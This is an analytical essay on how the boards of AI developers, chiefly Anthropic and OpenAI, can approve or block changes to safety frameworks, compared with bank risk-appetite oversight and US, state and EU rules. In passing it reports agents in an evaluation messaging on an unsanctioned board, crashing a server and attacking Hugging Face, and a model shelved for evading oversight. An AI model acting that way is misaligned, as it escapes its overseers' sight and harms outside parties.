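Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the shares held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust let the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board, but give it no vote on other shareholder matters and no claim on profits. The Trust also advises the board and executives on the benefits and risks of AI, so it has only an advisory role when Anthropic changes its safety framework. However, Anthropic needs the Trust's consent for a Risk Report that depends heavily on what rivals are doing.

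If Anthropic's executives wanted to raise a capability threshold and the Trust objected, the Trust would give its advice and the seven directors would vote. The change would fail if all four directors chosen by the Trust agreed with the Trust, but could pass by four votes to three if one of them sided with the executives. The Trust could then replace that director and hope the new board reversed the decision, but the model might already be on sale by then.

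Anthropic's seven co-founders also share control of a company that, under the prospectus, holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use this block. If a simple majority decides how the block votes, four founders can outvote all the other shareholders on these matters.

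In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees will receive a separate class of shares that can vote on a few matters. On this reading, a chief executive could not overrule the Trust alone, but he would need support only from founders and employees.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

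In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company. It appoints all the directors and can remove them.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and agreed not to object after OpenAI made certain promises. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, wanted the safety mission to take priority over the company's financial interests, according to Delaware News (2025). OpenAI also promised Delaware advance notice of major governance changes, according to Mondaq.

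According to OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards and can halt a release even if "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

The agreement also entitles the committee to an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security in developing and deploying models. This could be more important than the power to halt a release. Rewriting the Preparedness Framework is surely a safety action, so on a natural reading executives need the committee's approval to do it. That would give OpenAI's directors something close to a bank board's power over significant changes.

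However, OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, points out that OpenAI has not said which decisions it counts as "safety and security". If only releases count, executives could still rewrite the framework without the committee's consent.

### Who counts as independent

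The California agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. The nonprofit supervises the company, but in September 2026 nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning who chairs the Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI had promised that by late October at least one more director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that OpenAI made the same commitment to Delaware. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two new directors, but each was put on both boards.

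Not For Private Gain counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

| Director | Tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30bn fund for AI data centres |
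| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, a customer |

All six sit on the company's nine-person board. Their ties probably affect their judgement to different degrees. Taylor's business depends directly on getting better models from OpenAI. Vince's bank might benefit from better models too, but it would also be an obvious target for a model that could break into well-defended systems.

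Most of OpenAI's directors would probably pass the OCC's independence test, which only two directors of a bank have to pass. Stock exchanges generally let a customer's chief executive count as independent if the payments between the companies are small enough. OpenAI may therefore have more directors who count as independent than a bank needs, while a majority of its board has a commercial interest in its success.

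At Anthropic, Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board. Chairs usually set the agenda, so an executive may have considerable influence over when the directors discuss a problem. Anthropic also expects to be a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which would exempt it from the requirement to have a majority of independent directors.

### A risk officer the directors control

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a bank's chief risk executive is the Responsible Scaling Officer. The first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, both co-founded the company, and Kaplan was also its chief science officer when he took over in 2024.

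Financial Express lists about 242 million shares for Kaplan, so each $1 rise in the share price would add about $242m to their value. A founder serving as risk officer might speak more freely than a hired one, because the chief executive would find it hard to remove him. But he would also have much the same financial incentive as the chief executive to go ahead with a launch.

OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure shortly before the attack on Hugging Face became public. The California agreement gives the Safety and Security Committee no say in who holds that post or what the job pays. Executives can therefore choose who prepares much of the evidence the committee will use to judge them.

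The committee's chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and of the board's committees, and receives the same information as the directors. This access helps only if somebody has already told the directors about a problem.

Not For Private Gain's account of the Hugging Face incident describes several decisions made before the attack. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed a server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed evaluations three days later, and the attack began that weekend.

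It is not public whether the committee heard about any of this beforehand. A bank's breach procedure would have required someone to grade the severity of the June discovery and decide whether the directors needed to know. Staff might have graded it too low, but the directors could have found out afterwards who made that judgement.

OpenAI's former directors have described similar problems. Former board members testified in 2026, during the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, that they had raised concerns about safety processes, according to Courthouse News. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that a governance expert, asked to assume the allegation was true, said a board could not accept such conduct.

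### Time and expertise

The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee might be able to get staff through the California agreement, which requires the company to provide, free of charge, the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about those needs, the nonprofit's board decides. But employees on loan would still depend on the company for their next job, so the committee would do better to hire some staff of its own.

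Taylor, the chair, told the court that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, so it would be unfair to treat his answer as a full account of its duties. The description is still odd, because the nonprofit's committee can stop a release.

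The directors' experience is more encouraging. Vélez and Vince run banks and should know how a board uses a risk appetite statement. Anthropic says that Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Companies cannot sell a medicine until a regulator accepts the evidence for it. These directors still need somebody independent to tell them whether a hacking test is any good, though none of them needs to design one.

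thezvi makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's Trust, which he thinks looks like a good corporate governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who understand companies can choose capable directors. They may find it harder to notice that a technical definition has made a promise weaker, as Anthropic's change to its automated-research threshold did in July 2026.

### When a founder holds the votes

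A founder can control a company without owning most of it. Suppose a company has 900 ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder owns 100 special shares with ten votes each. She owns 10% of the company but has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or about 53%. Alphabet and Meta both have shares of this kind.

| Company | Who controls the election of directors | Chief executive's part |
|---|---|---|
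| Anthropic | The Trust for a majority, the co-founders for the rest | One of seven founders |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's board | One of its ten directors |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | None, apart from his own shares |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about three-fifths of the votes | Zuckerberg is chief executive |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, with most of the votes | Musk is chief executive |

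At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive can replace the directors whose approval he needs. If Meta's directors refused to weaken its safety framework, Zuckerberg could elect others who agreed with him. Having independent directors and a good risk officer would not change that. At Alphabet, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace the directors only with Page and Brin's support.

A board vote might still slow a founder down, because he would have to explain the change to directors, and firing them would attract attention. Listed American companies must also disclose the reasons when a director resigns over a disagreement about policy. These are real deterrents, but a founder who cares enough about a launch can go ahead despite them.

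Founders can also be more cautious than other shareholders, since nobody can easily dismiss them for giving up profits. In that case the founders are protecting the public, and the directors' vote adds little protection.

A board can lose a dispute with management even when no founder controls the votes. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and nearly all of the company's employees then threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. They had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep the company together without him. A vote to delay one model is far less drastic than dismissing a chief executive and should be easier to sustain.

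### Two delays and a shelved model

When OpenAI restructured, the critic Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. Kolter gave evidence against this in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that the Safety and Security Committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

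Kolter's account describes the best documented example of directors at an AI company restraining a release, but it leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long, and why. It also does not show what happens when executives disagree with the committee. If they accepted both requests for a delay without argument, they may not have much minded the delays.

There appears to be no public record of an AI company's board refusing a revision to its safety framework, though Anthropic's directors have had several chances to do so. They may have sent drafts back privately, or executives may have dropped proposals they expected the board to reject, but neither would appear in a changelog.

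OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is harder to interpret. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users. The article attributes the decision to OpenAI and does not mention the board or the committee. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" on the company's part and argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

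The public record therefore does not show who decided. The executives may have shelved the model themselves, or the committee may have told them to. Or the committee may have asked for more evidence, as it had done before, and the executives may have concluded that they could not provide it. If the executives acted alone, the case shows that managers sometimes choose caution, but not whether directors could have stopped them from releasing the model.

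### Why loyal directors may want more risk

Even independent and well-informed directors might approve a dangerous launch because it is good for shareholders. Suppose a developer worth $100bn can launch a model that will probably earn $2bn but has a 1% chance of causing $400bn of damage instead. The company would have to pay what it could towards the damage, which would wipe out its shareholders, but they would not have to pay the rest.

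| | No disaster (99%) | Disaster (1%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Gain $2bn | Lose $100bn | Gain $0.98bn |
| Everyone else | No change | Lose $300bn | Lose $3bn |
| Together | Gain $2bn | Lose $400bn | Lose $2.02bn |

The example leaves out the benefits to customers, which could be large. But on these figures, directors who served only the shareholders should vote for the launch, even though it makes people as a whole worse off. A risk appetite statement would not stop them, because they could approve an appetite that allowed the launch, and their executives would stay within it.

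Banks provide some evidence for this concern. Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz (2012) compared the share returns of large banks around the world between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks whose boards were more shareholder-friendly, by conventional measures of good governance, had significantly lower returns. These banks had been no less risky than the others before the crisis.

One explanation is that these boards pursued the risks shareholders wanted, and those risks turned out badly. Lehman's directors fit this description, since they all said they had supported its growth strategy. The study shows only a correlation, though, and a bank's share price does not measure the harm it did to outsiders. The study gives more reason to doubt that a shareholder-friendly board will be cautious than to conclude that such boards caused the losses.

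John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon argue in "Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value" (2014) that maximising the share price is a poor guide for banks whose failure could damage the whole economy, partly because many shareholders also own shares in other companies. Those shares lose value too when such a bank fails.

Suppose a pension fund owns 5% of the AI developer and 5% of every other listed company, and half the damage to outsiders would fall on those other companies. On average, the fund would gain $49m from its stake in the developer (5% of $0.98bn) and lose $75m on its other shares (5% of $1.5bn). Even if the fund cares only about money, it should want the directors to refuse the launch.

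A founder with most of her wealth in the developer does not have the pension fund's financial reason for caution. If she also holds most of the votes, the fund and other shareholders with that reason can do little to make the company more cautious.

### What a public purpose changes

Anthropic and OpenAI can answer this argument because their directors do not serve shareholders alone. Under its prospectus, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors could refuse the launch in the example because of the expected $3bn loss to everyone else. But this duty does not fix how much weight each interest gets, so a director who voted for the launch could also say she had balanced them.

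OpenAI's rule is stricter. On safety and security issues, its directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, so the gain of $0.98bn should not count in their decision. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary companies and have no comparable rule.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's directors follow this rule. Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant", partly because of the Hugging Face incident. The incident is weak evidence about the directors' motives, since directors who thought only about safety could still have been badly informed. Directors with commercial ties may also sincerely believe that what helps the business helps the mission.

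The mission can also become a reason to take more risk. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pause pledge because it worried about careless rivals. According to thezvi, the company says in its prospectus that AI that improves AI is the core of its business plan and that, without such AI, it will lose to rivals. On that view, shareholders and the public both lose if Anthropic falls behind, so even a director with no interest in money could vote to weaken a safeguard. She could still ask the executives which rival is close and how they know.

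## What enforces a board's decision from outside the company

The OCC can order a large national bank to have its board approve the risk appetite statement. But since November 2026, its examiners have had less scope to criticise a bank for skipping that vote if doing so doesn't endanger the bank's finances. AI companies face weaker rules. California requires them to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks, and the European Commission can demand stronger safeguards, but neither requires their directors to approve a change.

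### Why a bank's directors insist on a vote

Suppose the chief executive of the invented bank raises its risk appetite from $6bn to $6.4bn and tells the directors six months later. The directors can reverse the increase and dismiss him without a supervisor's help. But if the bank is making good profits, they may prefer to approve the increase after the fact and take no further action. On one view, board approval binds bank executives because a supervisor would not let the directors excuse the breach in this way.

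The history of bank failures only partly supports the view that outside supervision enforces a board's limits. Lehman's executives raised a limit before telling the board, and outside supervision there was weak. But Silicon Valley Bank exceeded its limits for years under a supervisor that admitted it had not acted forcefully enough, so a supervisor must be willing to use its powers as well as have them.

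### From an examiner's finding to an order

Examiners at a large national bank can read the risk appetite statement, the board minutes and the reports on limit breaches. If they find a serious enough fault, they can issue a *matter requiring attention*. The bank then has to correct the fault, and its managers have to present the finding to the board. The practice dates from at least 1951, when instructions to examiners described these comments as one of the most important parts of an examination report (OCC and FDIC, Federal Register, 2026).

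A bank's failure to correct the fault is not in itself an *unsafe or unsound practice*, which is the legal ground for many stronger measures. If the OCC finds such a practice, it can order the bank to stop and in some cases fine it. The FDIC can end the bank's deposit insurance.

Section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act gives the OCC another way to enforce the heightened standards, which it can use alone or alongside its other powers. If a bank falls short of a standard, the OCC can require it to submit a written plan for meeting that standard, normally within 30 days. If the bank does not submit an acceptable plan, or does not carry it out, the OCC can order it to correct the fault. The OCC can then ask a federal court to enforce the order, and it can fine a bank that disobeys.

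At the invented bank, the plan might require the directors to vote on the $6.4bn at their next meeting and the executives to stay below $6bn until then. The board might also rewrite its delegations of authority so that the chief executive could not again think the decision was his to make.

### What the word "should" changes

The OCC can choose whether to enforce the heightened standards because they are guidelines that use "should". Under section 39, an agency must require a plan from a bank that falls short of a standard in a regulation, but it may decide whether to require one when the standard is in a guideline. An examiner who finds the missing vote could therefore accept the bank's assurance that it will not happen again.

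This discretion is useful for trivial faults. A bank whose directors approved the statement a week late should not have to write a plan about it. But the discretion also makes the strength of the standard depend on who runs the OCC and what they care about.

The OCC's enforcement manual, *PPM 5310-3* (2026), says that enforcement actions may address noncompliance with safety and soundness guidelines "in certain instances". In a bulletin on the manual, the OCC (2026) adds that it does not treat such noncompliance as a violation of law for the purposes of its general enforcement powers.

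### The August 2026 rule

On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a rule that ties most formal criticism of a bank to financial harm. It took effect on 2 November and leaves examiners with three kinds of finding.

| Finding | Grounds | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsound practice | Imprudent conduct that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or is likely to harm them or cause a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund | Comply with any enforcement order |
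| Matter requiring attention | Imprudent conduct that has done such harm, or could reasonably be expected to under foreseeable conditions; or an actual violation of banking law | Correct the fault and present the finding to the board |
| Supervisory observation | A weakness that does not meet either standard | Nothing |

Harm to a bank's finances means losses or other damage to its capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. The agencies declined to define "material" or "likely" numerically. They will apply a lower threshold for material harm to large and complex banks than to small ones, and will look at the large and complex banks in more detail, for instance at a single business line.

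Examiners can also issue a matter requiring attention for a violation of banking law, even if it has cost the bank nothing. The agencies intend to do this only for substantive violations, such as repeated ones or those involving misconduct by insiders. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention for Violations of Laws and Regulations* (2026) proposes to add a distinction between substantive and technical violations to the agency's regulations.

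The agencies argued that examiners and banks had been spending too much effort on policies, process and documentation, and too little on the risks that make banks fail. The OCC expects banks to save more than $100m a year because there will be fewer findings. It conceded that examiners might discover some risks later under the narrower standard, but thought this unlikely.

Several of the 36 comments on the draft were critical. Some commenters argued that weak policies and procedures are an early sign of financial trouble. Others warned that a supervisor who waits until harm is likely will often be too late, and will miss risks that are improbable but very damaging. The agencies replied that the claim about policies did not match their experience, and that the standard for a matter requiring attention is lower than "likely". In 2022, for example, examiners could have treated a sharp rise in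 interest rates as reasonably foreseeable and criticised Silicon Valley Bank for its exposure to one.

That is a good answer for dangers examiners can already see in a bank's accounts. It is less convincing for faults in how the bank makes decisions, because the resulting losses may come only after several more decisions. Consumer Finance Monitor says it remains to be seen whether the rule will meaningfully change how examiners work.

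Directors still have a self-interested reason to read a risk appetite statement before voting for it, because their personal exposure has not narrowed, according to Mondaq (2026). The agencies had planned to apply the new definition of an unsafe or unsound practice to individuals too, but dropped the idea. They also rejected a commenter's request not to hold directors responsible for approving a loan or policy unless the directors had breached their duties under state law.

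### A missed vote that costs nothing

The hypothetical bank's chief executive has bypassed the board, but the bank has lost no money and could still absorb $10bn in losses. Its examiners cannot call the lack of a board vote a violation of law, because the agencies do not treat departures from guidelines as violations of law. They would also struggle to show that the lack of a vote was likely to cause material harm.

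To issue a matter requiring attention, examiners would have to argue that a bank whose chief executive sets his own limit could reasonably be expected to suffer material harm in, say, a foreseeable recession. The argument would be weak if he had raised the risk appetite without a board vote just once, because the extra $0.4bn is only 4% of what the bank could bear. It would be much stronger if he had done so four times and the appetite now stood at $9bn, but by then most of the safety margin would be gone.

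Otherwise, examiners could make a supervisory observation, which the bank may ignore. They may not require a plan, track what the bank does in response, or turn the observation into a matter requiring attention just because the bank has ignored it for years. Managers do not have to show it to the board either, so executives could receive a written comment that they had bypassed the directors and keep it to themselves.

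The directors might still find out, because examiners may tell them informally and the heightened standards expect the risk unit to report a chief executive who does not follow the framework. Examiners can also consider the weakness when they rate the bank's management, which is partly why Mondaq advises banks to keep tracking observations.

According to Mondaq, a bank that disagrees with an examiner's observation can decide to accept the risk within its approved risk appetite. This is sensible if the examiners criticised, for example, an old computer system that the bank plans to replace, but it would be circular if they criticised how the bank approved the risk appetite itself.

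The OCC can still use section 39. In a footnote to the rule, the agencies distinguish the finding of an unsafe or unsound practice from the standards issued under that section. The OCC could therefore require a plan from the invented bank without showing that the missing vote had harmed its finances. But it would have to choose to act on the kind of procedural fault that its leaders have told examiners to treat as secondary. If the OCC adopts its 2025 proposal, the heightened standards will also stop applying to most of the banks they now cover.

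These priorities could change again. Mondaq notes that the agencies would usually have to consult the public before undoing the rule, but can revise their manuals much faster. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the examiners' manual for these findings, replaced a version only six months old.

An AI supervisor could not sensibly adopt the bank agencies' new test, because deleting a safeguard mostly endangers people outside the company rather than the developer's finances. The agencies declined to cover harm to consumers unless it involves a violation of law or threatens the bank's own soundness, and they treated risk to the wider financial system separately. An AI supervisor would have to start with harm to other people and act on risks that are well below "likely".

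### California's duty to publish and explain

California's main law on advanced AI, *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500m that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year (Mayer Brown, 2025). If a company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

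The framework must also describe the company's internal governance, according to DLA Piper (2025). A company whose directors vote on changes would probably mention it there, but the law does not require the vote. DLA Piper also points out that the law does not define "material modification", which leaves the same gap as the word "significant" in the bank rules.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue over these duties, for up to $1m per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and far less for the largest. The Attorney General can act against a developer that hides a change, publishes something false about it, or breaks its own framework. But a developer that openly replaces a strict rule with a lax one, and gives its reasons on time, complies with the law.

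The framework has to cover the thresholds the developer uses for catastrophic risk, so the developer could not delete them all. But it could delete or raise one of several, and the Attorney General would have no obvious power to reverse the change.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California in relying on published frameworks and reports of safety incidents. It places its oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, so officials there should be familiar with board-approved risk limits. But the act does not require directors to approve changes to a framework, and a fine for failing to publish a framework would not restore a threshold that a company had deleted from it.

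Illinois adds a check by outside auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) singles out Illinois among the states for requiring safety audits, which begin in 2028 under Senate Bill 315. An audit can show that a company broke its framework or that its controls do not work. Auditors do not run the company, however, so they could criticise a weaker rule but not reverse it.

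If auditors check only whether a company follows its current framework, a company that deleted a hard rule in 2026 could easily pass in 2028. Crowell & Moring reports that California passed laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, which may improve the quality of the audits.

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that covers internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. Until Congress passes such a law, a developer's duties to explain any weakening of its safety framework come mainly from the states and Europe.

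### The European code

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a company reassesses its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. Each update includes a changelog explaining what changed and why. Within five business days of confirming an update, the company gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. This resembles the Australian rule that a bank must send its regulator a revised risk appetite statement within ten business days.

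The code also divides responsibility for risk much as the banks' three-lines model does. It assigns oversight to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body. Someone outside day-to-day management is therefore responsible for monitoring how the company handles risk, but the code does not require the directors to approve a new version of the framework.

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher. It can require a company to reduce the risk from a model if an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns, and it can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission could therefore cancel much of the practical effect of loosening the framework, at least in Europe, even though it has no vote on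 the framework itself. It might not act before an accident, however, because it would first have to gather evidence about the model.

### The White House Accord

Directors get more attention in the accord that Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the one-page accord as voluntary.

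The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of directors. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee will "oversee and receive reports" from the internal teams and the external auditor or evaluator, and make sure that the company fixes any problems they identify.

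A bank's risk committee does this too, but it also approves the rules. The accord's description of the committee does not give it a vote on the framework, and the companies did not promise to publish changes. If executives deleted a threshold, the internal team might have no problem to report, because every control would be working as the new framework requires.

No public authority has to approve the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

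Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. He also holds enough votes to choose the directors who will sit on Meta's committee. The accord allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, but for now no authority could use the accord to reverse a company's decision to loosen its safety framework.

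### A developer deletes a threshold

On 1 December 2026, the executives of the hypothetical AI developer delete the rule that a model scoring 60% or more on Cybench needs level 3 security. The company's new model scores 63%, its security is at level 2, and it plans to release the model on 22 December. It earns more than $500m a year and has signed both the European code and the White House Accord.

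| Who | When they must learn of the deletion | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's directors | Beforehand, if the company's own rules require a vote; otherwise no fixed date | Refuse it or reverse it |
| The European AI Office | By 8 December | Ask for an explanation; the Commission can later demand safeguards or restrict the model in Europe |
| The public and California's Attorney General | By 31 December, if the change is material | Criticise it; the Attorney General can sue over a missing or false explanation |
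| New York's oversight office | No date, since the act takes effect a month after the deletion | Examine the framework as it stands in 2027 |
| Outside auditors | No date under the accord; audits in Illinois start in 2028 | Report on it |

Of the people on this list, only the directors could block the deletion, but none of these laws or promises guarantees that anyone will ask them. If the company's rules leave such changes to executives, the directors might learn of the deletion after the AI Office does.

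The American public could learn nine days after the launch that the security rule had been removed. A careful reader might notice its absence earlier, in the transparency report that California also requires by the time a company releases a new model. An employee could report the removal sooner. The law protects certain safety staff from retaliation if they tell the authorities about a serious danger, but disagreeing with the removal of a rule is not enough to qualify.

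If the executives had kept the rule and launched the model anyway, they would have broken their own framework, and the Attorney General could have sued. They avoid that violation by deleting the rule first and explaining the deletion on time, but they launch the same model with the same security. A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises, but lets them withdraw a promise at will, gives executives a reason to rewrite the framework whenever they expect to breach it.

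They could attract even less attention by changing the test and leaving the framework's wording as it is. California's duty to publish applies to modifications of the framework, and the company could argue that it had made none.

At a large bank, an examiner who noticed that a limit had disappeared could ask for the minutes of the meeting at which the directors approved the change. OpenAI promised California that a committee of directors would have an approval right over its safety actions, so the state's Attorney General may likewise be able to ask whether the committee approved the deletion and, if not, why OpenAI thought approval was unnecessary. But that promise came from negotiations over OpenAI's restructuring and does not bind any other developer.
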